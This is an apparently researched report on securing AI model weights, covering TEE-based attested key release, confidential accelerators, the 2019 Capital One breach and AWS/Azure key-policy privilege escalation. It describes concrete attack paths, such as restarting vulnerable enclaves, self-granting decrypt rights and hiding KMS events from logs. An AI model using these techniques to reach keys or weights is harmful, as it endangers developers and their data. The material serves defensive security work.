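With the KMS inside the TEE, the hardware that protects the running model also protects the key. Nobody has an administrative interface for the key, and the request for it does not cross the internet. However, some TEEs have no permanent storage and no private source of randomness from which to regenerate the key after a restart. The paper's workaround is to keep the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down. A power failure could then destroy the only copy of the key, unless the developer runs several such TEEs that share it.

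Replacing the software is awkward for a related reason. A new version has a new measurement, so the old version must be set up to pass the key to it. Whoever decides which new versions can receive the key has some of the power that a key administrator would have had.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest levels, SL4 and SL5, as effectively requiring the third placement, because RAND requires the key to be created and stored confidentially within the TEE. In the other two placements, the wrapping key is created and kept outside the TEE, however strictly the KMS checks attestations.

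This is awkward for a large fleet if "the TEE" means a single machine. If it means every machine running the approved loader, one TEE can check another's attestation and pass it the key, following the same six-step release with a TEE in place of the KMS. The second reading is far more practical, but it means a single compromised TEE can expose the whole fleet's key.

With any placement, the paper also suggests logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights and, for particularly risky models, keeping the KMS offline except when a server has to load the model. Keeping it offline would suit a model that a few researchers use under close control, but a popular service starts new servers so often that its KMS would rarely be offline for long.

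### What can still go wrong

#### Old software that the KMS still accepts

If engineers fix a security flaw in the loader but forget to withdraw approval of the old version's measurement, an attacker who controls a host can start the flawed version again. The attestation is genuine, so the KMS releases the key, and the attacker then uses the flaw to access the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" ("enclave" is another name for a TEE).

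The remedy is to remove the old version's approval at once. But a developer updates a large fleet gradually and wants the old version to keep working during the changeover, so the KMS will probably accept both versions for some time.

#### A compromised build

A measurement proves which program is running, but not that the program is trustworthy or that it matches the source code the auditors read. Someone who breaks into the build environment can add a few lines that copy the weights out, and the resulting program will still have a valid measurement. If the developer approves that program, the KMS will release the key to it.

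The strongest defence in the paper is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. Two parties can then build the loader separately and compare the results. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the final packaging for the TEE. Where that isn't possible, the paper suggests using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or relying on a program that a third party has built and checked.

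Outside tools and libraries are another weakness. The paper cites a 2016 conference talk by Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Luis Merino, who showed that software for building Intel SGX enclaves was downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty package and adding only what the loader needs, but running a large model usually requires a big software library such as PyTorch, which limits how small the loader can be. The loader's code must also handle whatever a hostile host sends it, and a bug there could give the host control of the TEE.

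#### Encrypted weights kept for later

Someone who steals the encrypted weights can store them in the hope of decrypting them later, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A breach of the KMS, a new weakness in the cipher, or a quantum computer might make that possible.

A quantum computer would probably not help much in breaking the encryption on the weights themselves. The best known quantum method for searching keys would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key, which is far too many to carry out. The public-key encryption in step 5 is more exposed because a large quantum computer could break widely used systems such as RSA. An intruder on the host could record the encrypted reply from the KMS and keep it with the encrypted weights. Years later, the intruder might recover the data key, unless the developer had used post-quantum encryption for both the reply and the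 connection that carried it.

Cloud providers are working on post-quantum key management. In June, a Google Cloud session at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, covered building it into the company's services for confidential AI. An upgrade would protect only new traffic, not traffic that someone has already recorded.

A stolen model loses much of its commercial value while the thief waits, because models go out of date quickly. A thief who waits is a greater concern if the model could help someone make a weapon, because that help could still be useful years later.

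Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same KMS key, since a breach of that key would expose all of them. Separate keys limit the damage from a single breach, but there are more keys to manage.

#### Plain copies left over from training

The design protects a model only after it is encrypted for the inference service. If training takes place outside a TEE, unencrypted weights exist before that point, and a thief who obtains them doesn't need the key. The paper suggests that the developer either harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted copies as soon as the encrypted model is ready, or train the model inside a TEE and encrypt it there.

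The first is easier, but it works only if the developer finds and deletes every copy. Researchers usually want to keep working with a model after its release, so some of those copies are in daily use. The second would also keep the weights away from the developer's own staff, but the paper leaves its design to others. The paper also does not cover backups, although it names insecure backups as one thing that could defeat the protection.

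### Bringing the accelerator inside

GPUs and similar AI chips, known as accelerators, are physically separate from the main processor. A TEE that covers only the processor therefore leaves the weights unprotected on the accelerator that uses them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect the weights there.

One option is an accelerator with its own TEE. It receives encrypted weights, decrypts them into memory that only it can read, and disables the debugging features that might reveal them. In the purest version, the KMS releases the data key to the accelerator alone, and the main processor only passes along data it can't read. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. This requires two TEEs, and a flaw in either could expose the weights.

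The other way is to attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's TEE. The hardware can block every program outside the TEE from reaching the accelerator, or the developer can treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE. The weights travel unencrypted from the processor to the accelerator, and the paper acknowledges that this approach "is not airtight". Treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE also puts the entire operating system, including any bugs, inside the TEE.

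The paper treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves aside the links between accelerators. For a frontier model those links matter. Google's TPU 8t, a recent AI accelerator, has 216 GB of memory, so the 2 TB model of the earlier example would need at least

$$\frac{2{,}000 \text{ GB}}{216 \text{ GB}} \approx 9.3,$$

or 10 chips, before allowing for anything besides the weights. The chips exchange data constantly as they work. In 2026 conference slides, the software company Nutanix lists these GPU-to-GPU links as unprotected on NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and calls the gap "huge" for models spread over several GPUs. The links normally carry intermediate results and not the weights themselves, which makes the gap a more direct threat to users' data. But a design meant to stop intelligence agencies shouldn't rely on that.

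Nutanix reports a slowdown of 0–7% for large models running steadily on these GPUs, and 45–70% for work that involves a lot of loading. A server that loads a model once and runs it for days would mostly have the smaller slowdown, so speed is less of an obstacle than the larger figure suggests.

### What the chips support in 2026

NVIDIA is the furthest along. Its published architecture combines a TEE on the main processor with confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (2026) notes that cloud customers can already rent confidential GPUs. The software has also matured. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports that Hazy Research found no ready-made code for securely connecting a user's computer to a model on a confidential H100 and had to write its own protocol. NVIDIA now offers a reference design built from open-source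 components.

On 9 November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a new version of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon* (Dotson, 2026) describes a secure enclave built into the hardware to isolate weights and sensitive data. The system uses AMD processors as hosts, and AMD calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). Customers can't rent it yet. *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips* (Kitson, 2026) gives a launch date of 2027, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists the system as "Coming soon".

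According to AMD, the weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit to the TPU, and hardware isolation protects them while the TPU runs. The host checks each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. TechRadar points out that important security details remain unpublished and that, according to Google's documentation, customers currently can't attach any TPU to a Google confidential virtual machine.

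Google has nonetheless used protected TPUs itself for some time. In a technical brief on Private AI Compute, its service for handling users' private data, Google reports that it extended its hardware security to TPUs starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. Only attested software runs on the service's trusted machines, and administrators have no access to it. AMD's "first" therefore probably means the first such system offered to cloud customers. Those customers could include Google's competitors, since Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts frontier labs among nearly 100 organisations that use TPUs.

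The public evidence is less clear for Trainium, AWS's own AI chip. Rama (2024) reported that AWS had promised the second generation would support end-to-end encrypted data flow. In September 2025, AWS (2025) introduced attestation for its rented servers, including those with "AI chips and GPUs", which lets customers verify a server's software and configuration. A summary of an AWS talk that December, *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing*, adds that the feature works with AWS's KMS, so a customer could require a server to pass attestation before it receives a key.

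AWS's approach for Trainium looks most like the paper's option of treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE, because the attestation covers the server's software and AWS's announcement does not describe a separate TEE inside the chip. The isolation comes from Nitro, AWS's system for running virtual machines, which AWS says gives its operators no way to access a customer's server. The security firm NCC Group has reviewed AWS's claims about Nitro, and Saidi, an AWS engineer, writes that the company plans to let outsiders inspect the code and mathematical proofs behind its newest isolation software, which is more openness than most providers offer. Still, a developer that used Trainium with AWS's KMS would rely on AWS for the chip, the attestation and the key service, so a deep enough compromise of AWS could affect all three, whereas with an NVIDIA GPU at least part of the evidence comes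 from a different company.

### Whether anyone runs a frontier model this way

No frontier developer has publicly announced that its main service runs on weights that only attested TEEs can decrypt. Some companies use confidential computing for separate products. InfoQ (2025) reported that key services in Google's Private AI Compute run in an AMD-based TEE. In June, Google Cloud (2026) announced that Apple's Private Cloud Compute had expanded onto Google's cloud in a system built with Intel and NVIDIA. The AI developer Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, and Cohere's *Security Model* says customers need not trust the cloud provider, the control plane that manages the servers, or Cohere itself.

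These products exist mainly to keep customers' data private. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat data privacy and weight secrecy as independent goals that need separate designs. A service could keep every question confidential and still load its model from an unencrypted file that any administrator can copy. To protect the weights too, the developer has to encrypt them beforehand and release the key only after attestation succeeds.

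Customers will pay for privacy, which may still lead AI companies to protect their weights. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027, and argues that the same hardware could then protect their weights. Anthropic has so far put other projects first in its public roadmap.

There is also little experience of such defences in real services. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies on the security of AI models offered through the cloud, 50 of them about defences. Researchers had tested the defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

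## Capital One, 2019: a stolen cloud role could decrypt the data

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied the personal details of about 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. The bank had encrypted the files, but the cloud identity she had stolen could get them decrypted. An AI developer that stores encrypted weights in a cloud also relies on identities to control who gets decrypted data. The courts, the bank's regulator and the bank have published accounts of what went wrong.

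### The theft and the penalties

A misconfigured firewall exposed the temporary credentials of a role, a cloud identity with its own permissions that a server or program can use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), Thompson used the role to list more than 700 storage folders and copy data from those the role could read.

Thompson began hacking more than two years after she left Amazon, according to *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in the criminal case. She scanned millions of internet addresses for AWS customers with weak settings and did not use access left over from her old job. She obtained credentials from at least 200 customers and stole data from at least 30 of them.

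Most of what she took from Capital One came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019, which included names, addresses, dates of birth and incomes. She also got credit scores, balances and fragments of transaction records. Wiz's *Capital One incident* puts the total at nearly 30 GB. The bank found out on 17 July, 117 days after the copying began, when an outsider emailed that some of its data seemed to have leaked.

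In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) faulted the bank for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud around 2015, and criticised its network security, its controls to stop data leaving and its handling of alerts. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings. It settled customers' lawsuits for another $190 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

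A jury convicted Thompson in June 2022 of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud and abuse. The judge sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already served, plus five years of probation. The appeals court threw out that sentence in March 2025 as unreasonably light. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* reports that the same judge then imposed largely the same sentence, with three years of home confinement and $40.7 million in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for seven years in prison.

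### How the encrypted files became readable

Capital One (2019) said in its public statement that it encrypts its data as standard practice, but that in this incident "the unauthorized access also enabled the decrypting of data."

This is expected if the stolen role had permission to decrypt. A KMS processes requests made with valid credentials the same way whether they come from the owner or a thief, so a thief can decrypt data without removing a key from an HSM. As part of the fraud charge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleged that Thompson implicitly presented her commands as coming from users with permission to send them.

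Valid credentials also make a theft hard for the cloud provider to notice. Thompson had stolen data from dozens of AWS customers, but according to CIO Dive, AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, told Senator Ron Wyden after the breach that the company knew of no other "noteworthy" compromises of its customers.

Capital One did not explain which kind of encryption it used. AWS customers have several options, and the bank's statement is compatible with at least three:

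| Who encrypts the files | What a role needs in order to read them | Where the decryption happens |
|---|---|---|
| The storage service, with keys it manages itself | Permission to read the files | In the storage service |
| The storage service, with a wrapping key that the customer controls in the KMS | Permission to read the files and permission to use the key | The KMS decrypts the data key, and the storage service decrypts the files |
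| The customer, before uploading | Permission to read the files and a way to get the data key | On the customer's side |

With either of the first two, a thief can download readable files without ever handling a key.

In a 2021 civil complaint against the bank and Amazon, quoted in ClassAction.org's *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach* (2021), customers allege that the role's credentials automatically decrypted whatever the role was allowed to access, so that "one key unlocks both sets of doors". This is too broad as a general description of AWS. It fits keys that the storage service manages, but if the customer controls the wrapping key, a role can have permission to read a file and still lack permission to decrypt it, and the encryption is then a second barrier.

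None of these accounts describes a breach of an HSM or establishes that an HSM held the relevant keys. The criminal complaint's account of the intrusion and the OCC's findings are about firewalls, permissions and monitoring. The public evidence shows that the role could list the bank's folders and read some of them, and that this access was enough to get data decrypted.

The role probably shouldn't have had that access. Its name contained "WAF", for web application firewall, and a firewall has no obvious need to read old credit card applications. Wiz calls the role's permissions excessive. In a letter quoted by O'Gara (2019), AWS likewise referred to the intruder's "broader permissions to access resources" once past the firewall.

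### What happened to the tokenised fields

As well as encrypting its files, Capital One had tokenised some of the most sensitive fields, replacing values such as Social Security numbers with cryptographically generated stand-ins. The bank's software can link a person's records by their matching stand-ins, and only a few systems need the real number. According to the bank, the method and keys for recovering the original values were different from those used to encrypt the files, and "Tokenized data remained protected."

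That statement covers only tokenised data. Thompson still got about 140,000 Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and 1 million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. In January 2021, Capital One found about 4,700 more people whose Social Security numbers were in the stolen files. About one in 700 of the affected Americans had a Social Security number stolen, compared with about one in six of the affected Canadians for Social Insurance Numbers. The simplest explanation is that the bank had not tokenised those fields or files, and had tokenised Canadians' numbers much less consistently, but it did not address this in its statement.

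The tokenised numbers stayed protected either because the stolen role lacked permission to reverse the tokens or because Thompson never tried. A second key would not have stopped her if the same role could use both keys. It is plausible that she never tried, because she was copying files in bulk from many companies. If the storage service did the decrypting, she got readable files with no extra effort, but to recover the tokenised numbers she would have had to find and query another system. The case therefore gives decent support to separating both keys and permissions, but weaker evidence that the separation would have stopped someone determined to get the numbers.

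### What AWS changed

A server rented from AWS gets its role's credentials from an internal service called the instance metadata service. In 2019 a single simple request was enough to get them. AWS later added a second version, IMDSv2, which requires a program to obtain a session token and then present it when asking for credentials. A firewall that an outsider has tricked into relaying a request usually can't complete both steps. Customers could still use the old version, so the change protected only those who required the new one.

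Amazon and its critics disagreed about who was to blame. In a statement quoted in KrebsOnSecurity's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), Amazon attributed the intrusion to the misconfigured firewall and not to its own infrastructure. Senators Wyden and Warren replied that Amazon's competitors had dealt with this weakness years earlier, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a release from Wyden's office. Both sides have a point, since Capital One was responsible for the firewall and the role's permissions, but AWS was able to make the same mistake less damaging, as IMDSv2 shows.

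IMDSv2 makes credentials harder to steal by this route, but once someone has stolen them, the KMS will still accept them if the key policy allows it.

### The same theft against a model

Capital One could have removed the firewall's access to customer data, probably without breaking anything. An AI developer can't do the same with an inference server, the machine that runs the model for users, because the server needs both the encrypted weights and the data key. Someone who steals the server's identity can therefore get both, even if the developer has removed every unnecessary permission.

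Using temporary credentials helps only a little. Securosis' *What We Know about the Capital One Data Breach* points out that an attacker who keeps access to the server can get new credentials when the old ones expire. A thief trying to steal a model also needs the KMS only once, to obtain the data key.

The developer therefore needs the KMS to check something besides identity, such as where a request comes from. Some of the commands that copied Capital One's data came from an address belonging to a commercial privacy service, and a rule that accepted requests only from the bank's own network would probably have refused them. Such a rule doesn't stop an intruder who sends requests from the compromised server. Attested key release also checks which software is making the request, so stolen credentials alone would not be enough to obtain the key.

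Monitoring is another possible defence, and it might have caught the unusual activity in the bank's logs. The stolen role did not normally list storage folders, but it did so several times on 22 March, from addresses that the FBI believed belonged to the anonymity network Tor. An inference server should be easier to monitor than most machines because it should need the data key only when it loads a model. A request at any other time, or from an unfamiliar address, would justify an immediate alarm. The alarm would come too late to protect the data key, but it might come before the thief had copied the weights.

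A developer would have more time than the bank did to stop a theft, because model weights take longer to copy. The bank's 30 GB would take four minutes to copy at 1 gigabit per second, while a 2 TB model would take hours, or 18.5 days under an egress limit of 10 megabits per second. The extra time helps only if monitoring detects the theft before the copying finishes. If a developer took as long as Capital One to discover a theft, a thief working under the 10-megabit limit would by then have had the whole model for more than three months.

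The developer can't protect weights by tokenising them, because the server needs the real numbers to run the model. It can still divide them up. Suppose it has ten models:

- If one role can decrypt all ten, a thief who steals that role can take all ten. Giving each model its own wrapping key changes nothing as long as the role may use every key.
- If each model has its own key and its own role, and no role can read another model's files, the same theft exposes one model.

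The second arrangement takes more work to run, but it would keep an intruder on a public chatbot's servers away from an unreleased model, provided the intruder could not change the permissions. Some of the credentials Thompson stole from other AWS customers allowed more than reading data. According to the Ninth Circuit, she used stolen credentials to create servers in customers' accounts and mined cryptocurrency there at their expense. Creating servers is a control-plane power, and an intruder who could also change roles and key policies could give himself access to the other nine models.

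## AWS and Azure key policies: an administrator can change who may decrypt

Paige Thompson used a role that could already decrypt Capital One's data. An intruder who takes over a cloud administrator's account may not need to find such a role, because he can give an identity he controls permission to decrypt. AWS and Azure both let customers separate the people who manage a key from the people who use it, but in some common configurations the managers can give themselves permission to use the key.

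### How AWS decides who may use a key

Every KMS key has exactly one key policy. By default, AWS refuses everyone, including the person who created the key and the account's root user (the owner's login), unless a rule allows the request. Permission can come from any of three places:

- The key policy can allow the caller directly.
- A grant can allow the caller. A grant is a separate permission that lets one identity use one key. AWS's own services often use grants for short tasks, because they can create and delete one without editing the key policy.
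- An IAM policy can allow the caller. IAM (identity and access management) is AWS's general system of permissions for users and roles. An IAM policy can open a key only if the key policy lets the account use IAM policies for that purpose.

An explicit denial overrides any of these. For a caller in the account that owns the key, the rule is roughly

$$\text{allowed} = (P \text{ or } G \text{ or } (A \text{ and } I)) \text{ and not } D$$

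where *P* means that the key policy allows the caller, *G* that a grant does, *A* that the key policy accepts IAM policies, *I* that an IAM policy allows the caller, and *D* that some rule denies the request.

According to AWS's *Default key policy*, when a program creates a key without specifying a policy, the key gets a default policy with one statement, which gives the account full access and lets IAM policies grant access to the key. Unless the customer changes that default, anyone who can write IAM policies in the account can give themselves permission to decrypt without changing the key policy.

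This can quietly defeat attested key release. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), a security firm's guide to AWS's TEEs, includes a key policy with two statements: one that allows decryption only to a TEE with an approved measurement, and the default statement. Under this policy, any role whose own IAM policy allows decryption can decrypt without an attestation, though a reader might assume that only the root user and the TEE can use the key.

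Trail of Bits recommends naming a specific administrator instead of the whole account, or adding a statement that denies access to everyone else. AWS also publishes a version of the default statement that covers only the root user, so that IAM policies can no longer grant access to the key.

### Using a key and administering it

When a customer creates a key through AWS's web console, the default policy can separate key users from key administrators. Users can encrypt, decrypt and generate data keys. Administrators can disable the key, schedule its deletion and edit its policy, but cannot decrypt with it.

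AWS warns that administrators can give themselves the permissions they lack, because they can change the key policy and create grants. Separating the duties still prevents casual or accidental access, and an administrator who wants to decrypt must first make a change that leaves a record.

Companies that restrict who can edit a key policy may overlook grants, which also give permission to use a key. AWS compares the right to create grants with the right to set the key policy. Someone whom a policy allows to create grants can let an identity in another organisation use the key, even without having permission to decrypt themselves. One key can have up to 50,000 grants, so an extra one could be hard to spot on a key that already has many.

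Some companies write access rules that depend on a key's tags or aliases, so anyone who can edit those labels can also change who has access to the key.

### The administrator who edits the policy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply this to model weights in a scenario where an intruder has taken over the developer's AWS administrator account. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage and identifies the KMS key that protects them. He then gives himself permission to decrypt with a simple edit to the key policy. The KMS decrypts the data key for him while the wrapping key stays in its HSM.

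The example is hypothetical, but an ordinary AWS administrator has the rights it requires under the default key policy. If the policy instead names one other person as the key's administrator, AWS will reject the intruder's edit, and he will have to find a way to bypass that person's control of the key.

A stricter policy can deny everyone the right to change it. AWS discourages customers from locking themselves out this way with a safety check, which customers can override. Trail of Bits considers the result "quite immutable" when the policy also ties decryption to one exact program. But any fix to that program changes its measurement, so the policy will reject the new version. For each update, the developer would need a new wrapping key and an approved way to move the data key to it.

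The policy can instead accept any program signed with the developer's signing key. Routine updates then need no policy change, so fewer people need permission to change the policy. But anyone who can use the signing key can get a malicious program accepted, so the developer has to guard that key about as carefully as the policy.

### Resetting a locked key through AWS Support

Even a key policy that no remaining user can change isn't final. If a customer deletes the only user who can manage a key, AWS tells the customer to contact AWS Support to regain access. *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation* (Wittig, 2024), a post on the blog cloudonaut, describes how one administrator could use this recovery process against another.

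Wittig describes a case in which Bob has set a key's policy so that only he can manage the key. His colleague Alice has full administrator rights over the same AWS account but none over the key. She gets AWS Support to reset the policy, which gives her administrator access to the key. She then schedules the key for deletion, but she could as easily have given herself permission to decrypt with it.

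This worked only because Alice could delete Bob's identity and change the account's contact details, which AWS relied on to confirm the request. The account also had to have an AWS support plan, and nobody else could be able to manage the key. Under the default policy, she would not have needed AWS Support because her IAM permissions would already have covered the key. The weakness therefore affects customers who have tried to set a stricter policy than the default.

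Wittig suggests an organisation-wide rule to stop administrators from changing the contact details. He also suggests controlling access entirely through IAM rather than key policies, which avoids a false sense of security but leaves Alice in charge of the key.

He would prefer AWS to be unable to reset key policies. That makes sense for a dangerous model, and it resembles RAND's rule that at SL5 nobody should be able to recover a lost key. But most AWS customers are probably more likely to lock themselves out by accident than to face someone like Alice, and for them a reset prevents permanent data loss. In August 2026, Trail of Bits still treated a reset by AWS Support as possible and did not know how AWS authenticated the requests.

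### Azure's older access policies

Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing keys, passwords and certificates, has two systems for controlling access. In the older one, each vault has its own list of access policies. In the newer one, Azure role-based access control (RBAC), customers assign roles that grant specific permissions.

Datadog's *Escalating privileges to read secrets with Azure Key Vault access policies* (2024) reported that a test user with the Key Vault Contributor role could add itself to a vault's access policies and then read the vault's secrets. Microsoft's documentation had stated that this role could manage vaults but could not access the keys, secrets or certificates in them. Any other role with permission to change the settings of a vault that used access policies could do the same. If the vault held a wrapping key that the hardware won't export, an intruder with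 such a role could presumably give himself permission to decrypt with it, which is enough to get the data key.

Datadog reported this on 25 October 2024. Microsoft added a warning to its documentation on 31 October and closed the case on 11 November, replying that the behaviour "is not a vulnerability" because these users can manage access policies. That fairly describes how the product works, but customers who had relied on Microsoft's earlier description of the role would have had good reason to think that users with that role could not access their keys.

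The fix is to use RBAC. Microsoft says that only the Owner and User Access Administrator roles can manage permissions under RBAC. A contributor can't switch a vault back to the older system without more rights, because Microsoft requires an unrestricted right to assign roles for that change.

Microsoft has since made RBAC the default for vaults created through version 2026-02-01 or later of its management interface. Customers can still choose access policies for new vaults, and existing vaults keep their current system. Microsoft will retire earlier versions of the interface on 27 February 2027, but that won't convert vaults that use access policies, which Microsoft still fully supports.

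RBAC reduces the number of people who can open a vault, but an Owner can still assign themselves a role that permits decryption. An intruder with an Owner's account is therefore in much the same position as the AWS administrator in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example.

### Taking the decision away from the account's administrators

A developer can give control over who may decrypt to a different account, a different login system or a group of people. Some of these arrangements add a system whose failure can stop the model from loading.

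| Arrangement | Who can still authorise decryption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Key in a separate AWS account | That account's administrators | The same as for any KMS key: new servers can't load the model during an outage |
| Organisation-wide rules | Whoever the rules exempt, and the administrators who can change the rules | A mistaken rule can block legitimate decryption |
| AWS CloudHSM, used directly | People and programs with logins on the HSM itself | New servers can't load the model unless another HSM is available |
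| Azure Managed HSM | Holders of the HSM's own roles, and the administrators who assign them | New servers can't load the model until the HSM is back |
| Keys held outside the cloud | The cloud and the external key manager must both accept the request | A fault in the external system or the connection to it stops new servers loading the model |
| Approval by several people | The required number of approvers, acting together | The operation waits if too few approvers are available |

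Servers that have already loaded the model can keep answering users during an outage, though the developer can't replace any that crash. The stricter arrangements are therefore more practical for model weights than for a database that uses its keys all day.

#### A separate account and rules above it

The easiest improvement is to keep the wrapping key in one AWS account and run the model in another. AWS then requires permission from both the key policy, in the account that owns the key, and an IAM policy in the caller's account. An intruder who administers only the account running the model can't edit the key policy.

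An intruder in the account most exposed to users could still take over a role there that the key policy trusts. But if the policy also requires an attestation, the role alone isn't enough, and he can't remove the requirement. This combination is probably the best trade-off of these options, because AWS still runs the key service and the developer gains a real barrier against intruders in that account.

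Large AWS customers group their accounts into an organisation with one management account at the top. *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works* explains that organisation-wide rules, which AWS calls service control policies, can take permissions away but cannot grant them. A developer could use one to forbid changes to the wrapping key's policy except through one closely guarded role. The developer could also block new grants, the other way to give decrypt access, but this could break AWS services that rely on them.

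These rules apply to identities in the member accounts but not in the management account, so they would not protect a key kept there. An intruder who takes over the management account could also remove the rules from the member accounts.

#### HSMs with their own users

AWS CloudHSM rents HSMs to customers who want to control them directly. According to AWS, the service has its own HSM users, separate from IAM, and the HSM checks their credentials itself. An AWS administrator may be able to create another HSM, but that permission does not let them decrypt with an existing key.

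CloudHSM can also require several officers to approve creating a user or changing another user's password. Without that rule, one dishonest officer could create a login for an accomplice or take over someone else's.

The inference server needs its own login to the CloudHSM, and an intruder who gets into that server could steal it. Also, many AWS services are designed to work with KMS, so a developer may connect the CloudHSM to KMS as a key store. AWS then uses key policies, IAM policies and grants to control access to those KMS keys, so an administrator who can change those permissions can again change who may decrypt, despite the dedicated hardware.

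CloudHSM also makes the customer responsible for having enough HSMs. AWS strongly recommends at least two, in separate groups of data centres, and at least three for critical work. If each HSM were unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, a single HSM would be down for about 88 hours a year, while two would be down together for about 53 minutes. Real failures are not fully independent, since a bad configuration change could disable every HSM at once.

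Azure Managed HSM also separates control of the keys from control of the cloud account. Microsoft's *Provide access to Key Vault keys, certificates, and secrets* notes that the access rules for vaults do not apply to it. The HSM has its own roles, which an owner of the Azure subscription does not automatically get. Holders of these roles still sign in with identities from the customer's Microsoft directory, so an intruder who takes over those identities could gain access without changing any roles.

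#### Keys held outside the cloud

With AWS External Key Store or Google Cloud External Key Manager, the wrapping key stays in a system outside the cloud provider's control. The cloud's KMS sends each request to that system, which can refuse it. The developer can also stop all further decryption by cutting the connection, even if an intruder controls the whole cloud account.

An external key manager needs its own rules about who can use the key. If it accepts every request from the developer's KMS, an intruder can still edit the cloud's key policy and get the data key. Even a rule that accepts only the inference server's role might not stop an administrator who can start a new server with that role.

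An external key manager that checks attestations would be much stronger. It would be close to the developer-run KMS in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, and would take as much work to build and secure.

#### Approval by several people

Requiring several people's approval works better for changes to a key policy than for routine decryption. A popular model may load on new servers at any hour, and people asked to approve each load would soon stop checking. Policy changes should be rare enough for approvers to read each one.

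AWS has a multi-party approval service, but *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only certain operations in AWS's backup and payment-cryptography services, and changing a KMS key policy isn't among them. In the payment service, customers can require at least two approvers before anyone imports a root certificate, which determines what other keys the system will trust (AWS, 2026). This applies even if the requester already has permission. The same control for KMS key policies would block the edit in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, unless the intruder could also approve it.

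In February, AWS (2026) fixed a weakness of this kind. Administrators of the company's login system could bypass the approval process by resetting approvers' credentials and impersonating them. Approvers must now also enter a code sent to their registered email address. This helps if someone else controls the email accounts, but an intruder who controls both the login system and the email accounts could still supply the two votes.

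CloudHSM's approval rules cover user management and some privileged operations by key users. They are the closest thing AWS offers to multi-person approval for a wrapping key, but a developer would have to avoid the KMS connection to benefit fully.

### What the logs show

AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records every successful KMS operation, including policy changes, new grants and decryptions. The example log entry in AWS's *PutKeyPolicy* (2026) shows who changed a policy, when, and from which internet address. According to AWS's *Decrypt*, the record of a decryption omits both the encrypted input and the decrypted result, so the log does not leak the data key.

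Security teams can buy alerts for policy changes. Elastic's *AWS KMS Key Policy Updated via PutKeyPolicy* (2026) describes one that the company created in April and rates as medium severity. That rating is sensible for a typical business, which may have many keys and legitimate reasons to change their policies. For the key that protects a frontier model, any unexpected change should alert on-call staff immediately, even at night.

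Elastic advises responders to restore a known-good policy, remove unauthorised identities, and limit the right to change policies to emergency roles. They should also check for new grants, since an intruder could use one to decrypt without changing the policy.

Because KMS produces so many events, AWS lets customers exclude all of them from a given log, so the record may be incomplete. An intruder with permission to change that setting could keep later KMS requests out of the security team's log, and turning the events back on would not add the missing ones. The log does record the change of setting, so that change deserves its own alert.

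When AWS rejects a request from another account to use a key, it records the rejection only in the caller's account. If the key is in a separate account, the team that guards it might therefore not see an intruder's failed attempts to use it from the inference account. The team needs the logs from both accounts, preferably copied somewhere that neither account's administrators can alter.

Since April, AWS (2026) has also shown when each KMS key was last used, with a reference to the log entry. This makes it easy to notice activity on the key of a retired model. It is less useful for a model in service, because the next legitimate request replaces a suspicious one as the last recorded use.

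Trail of Bits knows of no public, tamper-evident record of changes to KMS key policies. An outside customer or government that wanted to confirm that only attested software could decrypt a model would have to trust that the developer had described its policy accurately and that nobody had changed it since.

The theft of a data key is also easy to miss, because it may appear in the log as a single extra decryption among thousands of normal ones. A new grant usually takes effect within seconds, and the decryption can follow immediately. Restoring the old policy an hour later would not remove the attacker's copy of the data key.

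The security team may still have time to stop an intruder from copying the weights, especially under a strict egress limit. But an intruder who can read the storage could copy the encrypted file first and change the key policy only afterward. An alert on the policy change would then arrive too late, so the developer also needs an alert for bulk reads of the encrypted weights.

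## Microsoft, 2021 to 2025: failures in the provider's own systems

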